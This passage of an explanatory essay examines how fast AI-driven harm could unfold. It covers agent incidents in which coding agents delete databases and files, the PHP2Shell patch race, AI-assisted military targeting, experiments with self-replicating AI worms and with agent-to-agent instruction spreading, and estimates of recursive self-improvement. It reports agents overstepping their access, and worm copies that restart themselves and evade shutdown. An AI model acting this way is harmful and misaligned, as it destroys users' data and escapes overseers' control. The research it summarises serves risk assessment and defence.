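Speed mattered less here than one might assume from the nine seconds. The damage took a single command, and a person who typed it would have lost the data just as quickly. The agent contributed the decision to delete and a search for access that few employees would have undertaken. In Railway's account, Abdelwahab argues that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. Knight's technicians did the same under pressure, so people and agents differ at most in degree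 here.

Speed mattered more in another alleged case, from September 2026. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds. At that rate, about 466 files a second, someone who was watching the screen and stopped the program after 20 seconds would already have lost more than 9,000 files.

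### Attackers, defenders and the PHP flaws

When a software maker publishes a fix for a security flaw, attackers learn that the flaw exists, so users have to install the fix before attackers exploit it. For many of the flaws that attackers use, users no longer have any time to do this. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, tracks the average time from the release of a fix to the first known attack. In *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) it reported 63 days for 2018 and 2019 and five days for 2023. Its *M-Trends 2026* report puts the figure for 2025 at minus seven days, which means that attacks began on average a week before the fix was released. These averages cover only flaws that are known to have been exploited, which are a small minority of all flaws.

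Attackers also move faster once they are inside a network. CrowdStrike, another security firm, measures how long criminals take to get from the first computer they enter to a second one. Its *2026 Global Threat Report* gives an average of 29 minutes for 2025, down from 48 minutes the year before, and 27 seconds for the fastest case. A security team that reviews its alerts once an hour will usually be too late to stop a break-in from spreading beyond the first machine.

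In October 2026 this race involved much of the web at once. PHP is a programming language behind some 70 percent of websites, and two flaws in it, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let outsiders run commands on a server without logging in. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the flaws were more than a decade old. Researchers found several bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they did not seem exploitable. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of maintainers had known of the problem since then. In 2026 the security firm Calif, with help from AI, showed that attackers could exploit the flaws and told the foundation that maintains PHP.

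*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempted attacks came on 17 October, four days before the fixes. Amazon recorded one of them, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Word of the flaws also leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

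On 21 October PHP released corrected versions. Arghire (2026) reported that day, in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, that demonstrations of how to exploit the flaws were already appearing. Mass attempts to exploit them began shortly after the release. InfoQ found that website operators spent that day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had installed. Many servers were still running outdated versions the next day.

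By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass break-ins (SC Media UK, 2026, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). The same day, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another serious PHP bug, this time without an emergency fix. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) described patching around the world on 27 October, and on 30 October Whittaker judged that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. The headline of Ferreira's 4 November article still describes the exploit as ravaging servers, which is hard to reconcile with the other reports.

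The attackers therefore had a four-day start and apparently did little with it. One likely reason is that operators can restrict access to a website within minutes, before they have a fix or understand the flaw. This works roughly like the five-second pause in futures trading, but it keeps visitors out and works only if the operators have heard about the problem. The outcome also depended on Calif being first to work out how to exploit the flaws, because Calif reported what it found. A criminal group would have had no reason to tell anyone.

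### More flaws, but no wave of disasters

Public records for 2026 listed more than 100,000 software flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

If that steady share holds for the whole total, attackers have used about 1,400 of this year's flaws, compared with fewer than 700 of last year's, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly kept pace with discovery. The number of exploited flaws is a poor guide to the number of victims, because one flaw in popular software can lead to thousands of break-ins and another to a single one. The share could also rise, since attackers have had little time to use the flaws recorded in recent weeks.

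Damage might grow more slowly than the discovery of flaws, for several reasons. An attacker who already has one way into a hospital gains little from a second. Criminals also need time to choose victims, find something worth stealing and get paid, and finding more flaws does not speed up every step. People who wanted the flaws fixed probably found many of the new ones, and large software makers can now fix them in bulk. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

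Another reason is that most flaws are hard to turn into a working attack. The PHP case weakens this reason, because the maintainers had relied on that judgement for two years until researchers using AI proved it wrong. If AI makes such work easy, thousands of already known flaws that seemed harmless could become useful to attackers.

Smaller software projects are also falling behind with repairs. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that a critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4 percent of the total were marked as fixed. Some repairs may be missing from the ledger, but volunteers who maintain software in their spare time cannot speed up to match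 the reports. Until a reported flaw is repaired, the software's safety depends on the report staying secret and nobody else finding the flaw.

### Military targeting

In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI targeting system Maven helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds, but it isn't a measure of how long anyone spent checking each one, because many teams could work at the same time. Fifty teams working around the clock, for example, would have had 72 minutes per target.

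One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

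Outsiders can't tell from this evidence whether AI caused the deaths at Minab. If the main cause was an outdated record, a slow review using the same record could have led to the same mistake. Speed would still matter, because it leaves less time to look for newer information before a strike, which can't be reversed the way a trade can be cancelled or a database recovered. It also allows one bad source to affect many strikes before anyone notices the first error.

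### Automatic cut-offs and limited access

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines are faster than people but think that few real tasks require superhuman speed. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, they note that engineers are good at building narrow automatic tools for the fast part while people stay in charge of the whole. They also recommend circuit breakers, actions that people can reverse, and "least privilege", which means giving each program only the access its task requires. They oppose having a person approve every step, because they think the person would either approve steps without checking them or slow the system so much that less careful competitors would win. Their essay excludes military AI, but the danger of approval without checking clearly applies to a person who approves targets at high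 speed.

Circuit breakers work well when a simple measurement is enough to detect a problem. The futures exchange paused trading without anyone needing to know why prices were falling. Knight's system took in 212 orders and sent out millions, so almost any limit on outgoing orders per incoming order would have stopped the trading within seconds. A cap of 100 deletions a minute would have stopped the agent in the TechRadar case in its first second.

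Such a cap would not have helped PocketOS, which lost everything to one command. Only limited access or a delay before the deletion became final could have protected it. A circuit breaker would also not prevent a strike on the wrong building, because the software cannot distinguish it from a strike on the right one. Attackers will not install cut-offs in their own tools, so defenders can only limit what an intruder can reach.

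Least privilege is harder to apply to AI agents than to a reactor's control system. Companies buy agents to handle tasks that nobody has spelled out in advance, so it is hard to predict what access they will need. People also tend to grant too much access when that is easier. Abdelwahab says Railway already offered tokens limited to a single project, but that the steps for creating a token did not make clear which kind to choose, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work needed. Crane says customers had been asking for properly limited tokens for years.

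In the Flash Crash and the failures at Knight and Railway, people already had a suitable safeguard but extended it only after a loss, if at all. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the new circuit breakers as a good response to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. Futures trading already had an automatic pause that day, but individual shares did not get one until five weeks later. One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when losses passed a limit, but the system that sent out the orders had nothing similar. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions, but the interface that the agent used did not.

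Adding safeguards after a failure is acceptable when the first loss is survivable, but even then the lesson may not be learned. Knight lost $7.5 million and still did not change enough to prevent a later loss 60 times as large. When the harm can't be undone, the safeguards have to be in place before the first failure. Limited access and delayed deletion are the easiest to install that early, because nobody has to predict what the failure will look like. A circuit breaker needs a threshold set in advance, and the 2010 crash never reached the thresholds of the market-wide circuit breakers.

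## How fast AI-driven software could copy itself

The number of copies running is one factor in how much harm a faulty system does before someone stops it. When software copies itself, that number grows, and every new copy can make more. If each copy makes one other in a fixed time, the population doubles in that time and then doubles again:

copies = copies at the start × 2^(time elapsed ÷ doubling time)

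One copy becomes about 1,000 after ten doublings and about a million after twenty. Half of the copies appear during the last doubling, so the problem looks small until shortly before it is very large. Someone who responds one doubling time later has twice as many copies to remove.

Growth slows as targets run out. Once half the vulnerable machines carry a copy, half the random attempts that reach a vulnerable machine hit one that already has a copy, so each copy spreads at half its original rate. The number of copies over time follows an S-shaped curve, known as logistic growth. Growth can also slow while many targets remain, if the copies exhaust a shared resource such as network capacity or computing power.

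### The Slammer worm

A worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine without human help. The Slammer worm appeared on 25 January 2003 and attacked a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that pace, one infected machine would become 75,000 in about two minutes and twenty seconds.

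The real outbreak was almost as fast. *Inside the Slammer Worm*, a longer study by Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), reports at least 75,000 infected machines. Growth slowed after about three minutes because the copies were using up their shared network capacity. Within ten minutes, Slammer had infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines. Many network operators started blocking its traffic within an hour, which was quick for people, but by then almost every vulnerable machine had a copy. Slammer contained no instructions to do damage, yet its traffic alone disrupted cash machines and led airlines to cancel flights.

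Code Red, a worm from 2001, infected more than 359,000 machines in a day. While it was spreading freely, the number of infected machines doubled every 37 minutes, so a one-hour delay in responding roughly tripled it. With Slammer, a faster worm, a one-minute delay multiplied the number by more than 100.

### An AI worm on a test network

Slammer and Code Red each broke in the same way every time, so installing the right patch stopped them. An AI agent can instead look for a way into each machine it reaches. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built such a worm (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026) and ran it 15 times, for a week each time, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The worm used a language model that anyone can download and run on a single GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models.

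On average, the worm took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62 percent of the network. The longest line of descent was seven generations. Only 44 percent of attempts to take control succeeded, but when one copy failed on a machine, other copies tried.

The worm spread at a roughly linear rate at first and then slowed. It took about five days to reach half the network, averaging a little over three machines a day. At such a steady rate, each doubling takes longer than the last. Going from one machine to two takes about seven hours, while going from eight to 16 takes about two and a half days, compared with seconds for Slammer.

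Growth may not have been exponential because the researchers gave the worm a fixed supply of computing power. All 15 runs shared 30 GPUs, enough for about ten simultaneous requests to the model in each run, and every target took hundreds of requests. A new copy therefore gave the worm another machine to attack from but no extra capacity to run the model. A real worm might start with a single GPU and gain capacity whenever it captured another, so it could spread more slowly than the test worm at first and faster later. Guan and colleagues separately tested whether the worm could set up a working model on a captured GPU machine. It succeeded in 69 percent of 32 attempts, compared with 94 percent for ordinary copying, which relies on a model running elsewhere. A network of 33 machines is also too small to show a long exponential phase, even if one would occur on a larger network.

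Patching one hole did not protect this network, because the worm could look for another. Some of the weaknesses were bad passwords and careless settings, which software updates don't fix. The worm also used public warnings about flaws that became known only after its model's training ended. On three machines with such flaws, 41 of 67 attempts succeeded.

### Copying a whole model

Most of the Toronto worm's copies would be useless without a connection to a model elsewhere. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, 2026) tested whether an agent could copy everything, including the model, so that the new copy needed nothing from the old one. Each agent had to break into a server the researchers had built with one simple weakness, then get a model running there. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

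| Agent | Runs without a refusal | Working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open) | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (open) | 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open) | 31 | 13% |
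| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 48 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own files, so they copied the largest Qwen model, and their results show how well a strong agent can spread a weaker one. The percentages leave out refusals, which were common for some models. GPT-5.4, for example, refused in 46 of 82 runs. Refusals give little protection when a model is open, because whoever runs it can train it not to refuse. The samples are small, but the rise from 6 to 81 percent in nine months is far too large to be chance. Developers have released stronger models since.

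Each copy took between 30 and 60 minutes. In one run, a Qwen model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy, with no human help after the first instruction. Each copy had only one machine to attack next, so the run does not show how fast a population of copies would grow.

If every copy made another each hour, one copy would become 16.8 million within a day. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, so hourly doubling could not last a day even if all of them were vulnerable. Failed attempts also slow growth. At a success rate of 33 percent, a copy needs three attempts on average to make another. In the longer tests with the largest Qwen model, success fell from 19 percent on the first target to 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the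 third, but the targets had different weaknesses and the later ones may have been harder.

### Spread between AI agents

Instructions can also spread between agents without anyone copying a model to a new machine, because every agent attacked already has one. Zhang, Wei and colleagues tested this in *AgentWorm* (2026) on OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents that has more than 40,000 active installations. An earlier version of the paper called the attack ClawWorm.

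The attack succeeded in 63 percent of 2,250 trials, meaning the victim kept the instructions, carried them out and passed them on. The rate ranged from 40 to 84 percent depending on which of five models the agent used. In a further test of 90 chains of up to five hops, the average chain lasted 3.0 to 4.8 hops, depending on the route. On the least reliable route, the instructions became vaguer each time an agent rewrote them.

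Zhang and colleagues then calculated how an infection might spread among 40,000 agents if each infected agent contacted five others per "cycle". With the most resistant model, each infected agent would infect two more per cycle while most agents were still healthy. The number of infected agents would triple each cycle, so operators would have to clean two thirds of them per cycle to stop the growth. If operators cleaned only half, 37 percent of all agents would stay infected. With the least resistant model, they would have to clean 81 percent of infected agents per cycle to stop the growth.

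This calculation is only as accurate as its assumption about contacts, and it doesn't specify how long a cycle lasts. In the one example with timestamps, an agent was infected about a minute after the first message arrived. Agents that exchange messages all day in a shared channel could spread such instructions within minutes, while agents that rarely communicate might take weeks. OpenClaw already has an isolation setting that stopped the attack completely, but none of the deployments Zhang and colleagues examined had enabled the controls that could break the cycle.

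### What would change the pace outside a laboratory

The Toronto network was easy to attack. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, none ran antivirus software or an active firewall, and each could reach all the others. *A new AI-powered computer worm* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' defences, expects monitoring and login barriers to change the outcome considerably on real networks. In their own summary of the work, Guan and colleagues also say that even basic segmentation, which divides a network so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest, would substantially limit the worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that defenders can still cancel stolen passwords, cut off infected machines and patch the flaws.

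A real network can also be easier for a worm to spread through than the test network. In one run, Guan and colleagues accidentally packaged the network's administrator passwords with the worm, so they left that run out of their averages. The worm found the passwords, shared them among its copies and spread much faster. Some companies leave such credentials where software can find them, as PocketOS did.

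Hardware is probably the tightest limit on copying whole models. Air and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to be finding servers that have a suitable GPU, are reachable from the internet and are weak enough to break into. Few internet-facing servers have such GPUs, and the agents in the experiment didn't have to search because each was given its target's address. The Toronto worm partly avoids this limit, since a captured camera or office computer can use a GPU on another machine. But many copies must then share a few GPUs, and defenders who find those few machines can cut the other copies off from the model.

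Larger models take longer to copy because their files take longer to transfer. The files of the largest Qwen model total about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times the size of the single 404-byte packet that carried the Slammer worm. Sending them takes 16 minutes at one gigabit per second and more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second. Smaller models take less time to transfer and run on cheaper machines. They are also catching up in performance, and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model did as well as GPT-5.4.

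Such large transfers are also easy to notice, as is a GPU that suddenly becomes busy. O'Reilly considers this an advantage for defenders that will shrink as models get smaller. The advantage is already small at firms that work with AI, where people move models every day. The Toronto worm did not try to hide, but a criminal's version probably would.

Air and colleagues put the price of renting hardware that can run the smaller Qwen models at $1 to $2 an hour, so a thousand copies on rented machines would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day. If the copies run on stolen machines, the owners pay instead of the attacker. That gives the owners a reason to investigate, though perhaps only when the bill arrives.

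The Toronto worm spreads slowly enough to leave some time for a response, but many organisations would not detect it soon enough to respond. The worm took five days to reach half its network, while Air and colleagues cite a Mandiant figure that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder. Guan and colleagues expect the worm's five days to shrink as chips and models become faster.

### Whether uncontrolled copies could last

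A population of copies can survive without growing quickly, as long as it replaces the copies that people remove. If each copy makes a new one every ten days, the population grows when defenders need 20 days to find and delete each copy, but dies out when they need only five.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described this danger in 2024 as "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources and evade attempts to shut them down. AI companies at first took the danger seriously in their safety policies but have since given it less weight, according to Air and colleagues. Anthropic originally listed autonomous replication as an ability that would trigger stricter safeguards, then downgraded it in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release. Meanwhile, scores for self-replication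 in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025.

The best evidence that copies would be hard to eradicate comes from an accident during the Toronto experiment. Eighty hours into the run with the leaked passwords, the researchers shut down the worm by hand but missed one copy, even though they had built the worm and controlled every machine on the network. That copy still had the passwords and spread through the network again. In two other runs, a copy set itself to restart automatically if someone stopped it, although nobody had instructed it to. On the internet, nobody controls all the machines, and a worm that carries its own model doesn't rely on a central service that a company could switch off.

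It is less clear how such a population would start. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that 11 of 32 models tested at Fudan University copied themselves, but the researchers had given them prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". Air and colleagues note that the AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at copying in its evaluations. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* reports that METR's researchers do not think the models in their 2026 study could go rogue on a large scale without being detected. This is reassuring about models escaping on their own initiative, but not about people releasing a worm on purpose. *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Anthropic identified AI worms as a new threat in October.

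Uncontrolled copies would also be at a disadvantage against defenders. The most capable models are hard to steal and may need far more hardware than one captured server, so the copies would probably run on weaker, open models. They might also have trouble improving. Hintze's *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) found that small language models can reproduce and evolve in principle, but that reproducing by teaching offspring is still technically and economically infeasible for large models. Copying a model's files is much cheaper, but it produces an identical model, while defenders keep patching their systems and buying better tools.

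That disadvantage may not be permanent, because copies could switch to a better model that someone else has trained. In some of the Palisade runs, agents downloaded the Qwen model from a public library instead of copying it from the first machine, and an agent could download a newer model the same way. For now, a lasting population of copies would most likely be small and run on neglected machines with GPUs. But it could grow suddenly if a developer published a much more capable model that fits on the same hardware.

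## How fast AI could improve AI

AI systems could do the research that produces better AI systems, whereas copying a model only produces more systems with the same abilities. The better systems could then do the next round of research faster. This loop, called recursive self-improvement, is the main reason some people expect takeoff to last months or less.

### The idea since 1965

The British statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good's argument gives a reason why improvement might continue, but doesn't establish how fast it would be. If each improvement is harder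 to find than the last, a smarter machine may take as long to find the next one as its designers took to find theirs.

In a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that an AI able to rewrite its own program would improve its own ability to make improvements, which human scientists have never been able to do by redesigning their brains. He thought one project might then overtake the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) compares this self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission triggers fewer than one more on average and grows explosively if it triggers more than one.

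Hanson doubted that a single project could pull so far ahead. He thought capable systems consist of many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, which firms buy, copy and leak, so gains spread. Even so, extrapolating from the earlier transitions to farming and industry, he thought the world economy might one day double every few weeks or months.

Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds gives a reason to expect warning before AI greatly accelerates AI research. Someone will probably build an AI that is mediocre at AI research before anyone builds one that is excellent at it, and the mediocre one will already speed up research a little. If so, people outside the laboratories should be able to see the acceleration begin, provided they have access to the laboratories' data.

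### How the loop speeds up or slows down

Whether the loop accelerates depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Researchers summarise this in one number, the returns to software research, or r. It is how many times AI software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software efficiency means how much AI work of a given quality a fixed set of chips can do, and cumulative effort means all the relevant research anyone has done so far. If r = 2, doubling the effort doubles efficiency twice, so the same chips do four times as much. As a formula:

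efficiency = constant × (cumulative effort)^r

Doubling efficiency therefore requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed.

1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before, because it starts from a total that is larger by that factor.
2. The AI researchers work twice as fast as they did at the same stage of the previous doubling, because the same chips now do twice as much.
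3. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the time needed:

next doubling time = previous doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, the same time if r is exactly 1, and more time if r is below 1. In the table, the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling, in months | Total for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 17 months |
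| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2, 3.8 | 24 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 | 59 months |

Five doublings make software 32 times as efficient. With r = 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than 21 months. That is impossible, so r must fall at some point as software approaches the highest efficiency the chips allow.

The length of the first doubling matters as much as r does. If full automation cut the first doubling to one month, every total in the table would be a sixth as long, and even with r = 0.7 the five doublings would take only ten months. Progress can be very fast for a while even if it is slowing down.

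### Estimates of r and of the total gain

Researchers estimate r by comparing how much research went into a software field with how much its programs improved. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r at roughly 1.4 for computer vision and roughly 0.8 for a leading chess program. Eth and Davidson of the research group Forethought drew on such evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and concluded that the feedback could well be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even without more chips.

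A follow-up by Davidson and Houlden, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), uses a median of 1.2 for r and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling took six months, the first five doublings would take 14 months in total at the top of that range and 49 years at the bottom. Davidson and Houlden also assume that full automation would at first make software progress two to 32 times as fast, with a median of eight. They then estimate a 60 percent chance that AI would advance more in less than one year than it would in three years at recent rates of software and hardware progress combined, and a 20 percent chance that it would advance more than it would in ten.

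In the takeoff forecast that accompanies *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project estimates how much faster algorithms would improve with AI than with people working alone. The estimate is 5 times as fast with an AI that matches the best human programmers, 25 times with one that matches the best AI researchers, and 250 times with a superintelligent AI researcher. The scenario moves from the first of these systems to superintelligence in about nine months of 2027. These multipliers are judgements about systems that did not yet exist, so their precision is misleading.

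In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson had earlier estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20 percent of the mental tasks in the economy to AI that could automate all of them. He gave a 10 percent chance of less than three months, 25 percent of less than a year, 50 percent of less than three years and 80 percent of less than ten. This forecast covers a longer stretch of progress than the 2025 estimates and includes growth in hardware, so the two are not comparable. Under both, the progress could take months or many years.

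### Obstacles to the loop

The calculation above assumes that more AI labour can make up for a shortage of the computing power researchers need to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45. If the number of chips is fixed and doubling software efficiency doubles only the labour, research becomes 1.46 times as fast instead of twice as fast. Each doubling then takes less time than the last only if r is above about 1.8. With r = 1.2, five doublings take 46 months instead of 24.

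Better software would probably ease the shortage of computing power, because experiments would need less of it. If training a model takes half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many tests. AI researchers might also choose their experiments better and find more bugs before a run starts. How much this helps depends on whether ideas that work on small models also work on large ones. If researchers can only find out by testing on models close in size to the best current ones, the tests will need more computing power as those models grow, and the shortage will persist.

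The data do not settle whether labour can replace computing power in AI research. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), studied spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour could largely replace computing power, but when they accounted for the growing size of experiments, it could not.

Assuming fixed hardware is also a simplification. Computing power is tripling every year, according to Thomas Kwa of the testing organisation METR (Kwa 2026). Under Greenblatt's formula, that alone would make research about 1.6 times as productive each year. Revenue from AI also helps to pay for the chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing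 at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But building chip factories and power stations takes much longer than changing software.

Steps that AI cannot do are another obstacle. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work as a whole would go at most ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now produce so much code with AI that human review has become a bottleneck. One reply is that a tenfold speed-up would already be enormous. Another is that the limit disappears once AI can do the remaining steps too, so progress might jump just when people have got used to the bottleneck.

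Training runs also take time. A leading model can occupy a large cluster for months, and even a brilliant researcher cannot make the same run finish sooner on the same chips. In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argues that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. Retraining therefore slows the acceleration but need not stop it. The time it takes makes a takeoff within hours hard to believe, unless an AI can improve greatly without new training.

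The best-known evidence for diminishing returns comes from hardware. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping chip density doubling at its usual rate took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Because r already includes this effect, such findings don't prove that an intelligence explosion is impossible, though people sometimes cite them as proof. Ideas can get harder to find while r is above 1, as long as each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires.

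Narayanan and Kapoor object that AI still depends on slow feedback from real-world use. AI research may be an exception, because a laboratory can confirm within hours that a program makes training faster, and can use it without anyone's permission. An AI could therefore become excellent at AI research and computer security long before it could run a hospital. This makes their objection less reassuring about cyberattacks than about mass unemployment.

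### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

Most of the public evidence on AI-accelerated research concerns Anthropic. In May 2026 its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its products and systems, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Infobae reported that the share was above 90 percent in September, citing an Anthropic securities filing. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

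Kwa shows that research output may grow much less than the amount of code. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with that half. In a standard economic model, an eightfold increase in code then raises a researcher's total output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. The result hardly depends on how easily code and other work can replace each other. If other work were an absolute bottleneck, for example, researchers would have no use for eight times as much code.

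Progress depends on more than research output per person. If that output rises 2.8-fold and computing power stays the same, Greenblatt's formula implies that overall research and development would be about 1.8 times as fast.

| What grew | Times as much | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | 8 | second quarter of 2026 |
| Output per person, by staff's own estimate | 4 | March 2026 |
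| Research output per person, inferred from code | 2.8 | second quarter of 2026 |
| Overall speed of research and development, inferred from code | 1.8 | second quarter of 2026 |

The true gain could be smaller if AI uses more lines to do the same thing. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers' contributions were somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. Correcting for this would lower Kwa's estimate of output per person to about two. People also use AI to write programs that add little to research and that they wouldn't have written by hand. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and he notes that some colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

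Staff estimates are weak evidence. The fourfold figure is the median answer from 130 Anthropic employees, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers thought that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Models have improved a lot since then, but people may not have become better at judging their own speed.

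Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three numbers that every leading laboratory should make public, including the share of its AI research and development that AI leads. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26 percent of this work at the company in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervised. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. None of the work was fully autonomous, but Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of it.

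Claude's ratings of Claude could be consistently biased, but the same bias in both months could not easily produce a rise from 1 to 26 percent. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extends the trend and projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over than the first ones were.

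The remaining tasks may well be harder, because they include choosing what to work on. Anthropic tested its Claude models on this skill using 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. Given only the work up to that point, its best model in April 2026 proposed a better next step than the researcher in 64 percent of cases, up from 51 percent for its best model in November 2025. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen the next step well, the models proposed a better one only about 20 percent of the time.

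Claude is far stronger once someone has set the goal. In one test, a model has to make a small training program run faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. In another experiment, a team of Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers had closed 23 percent in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the solution did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

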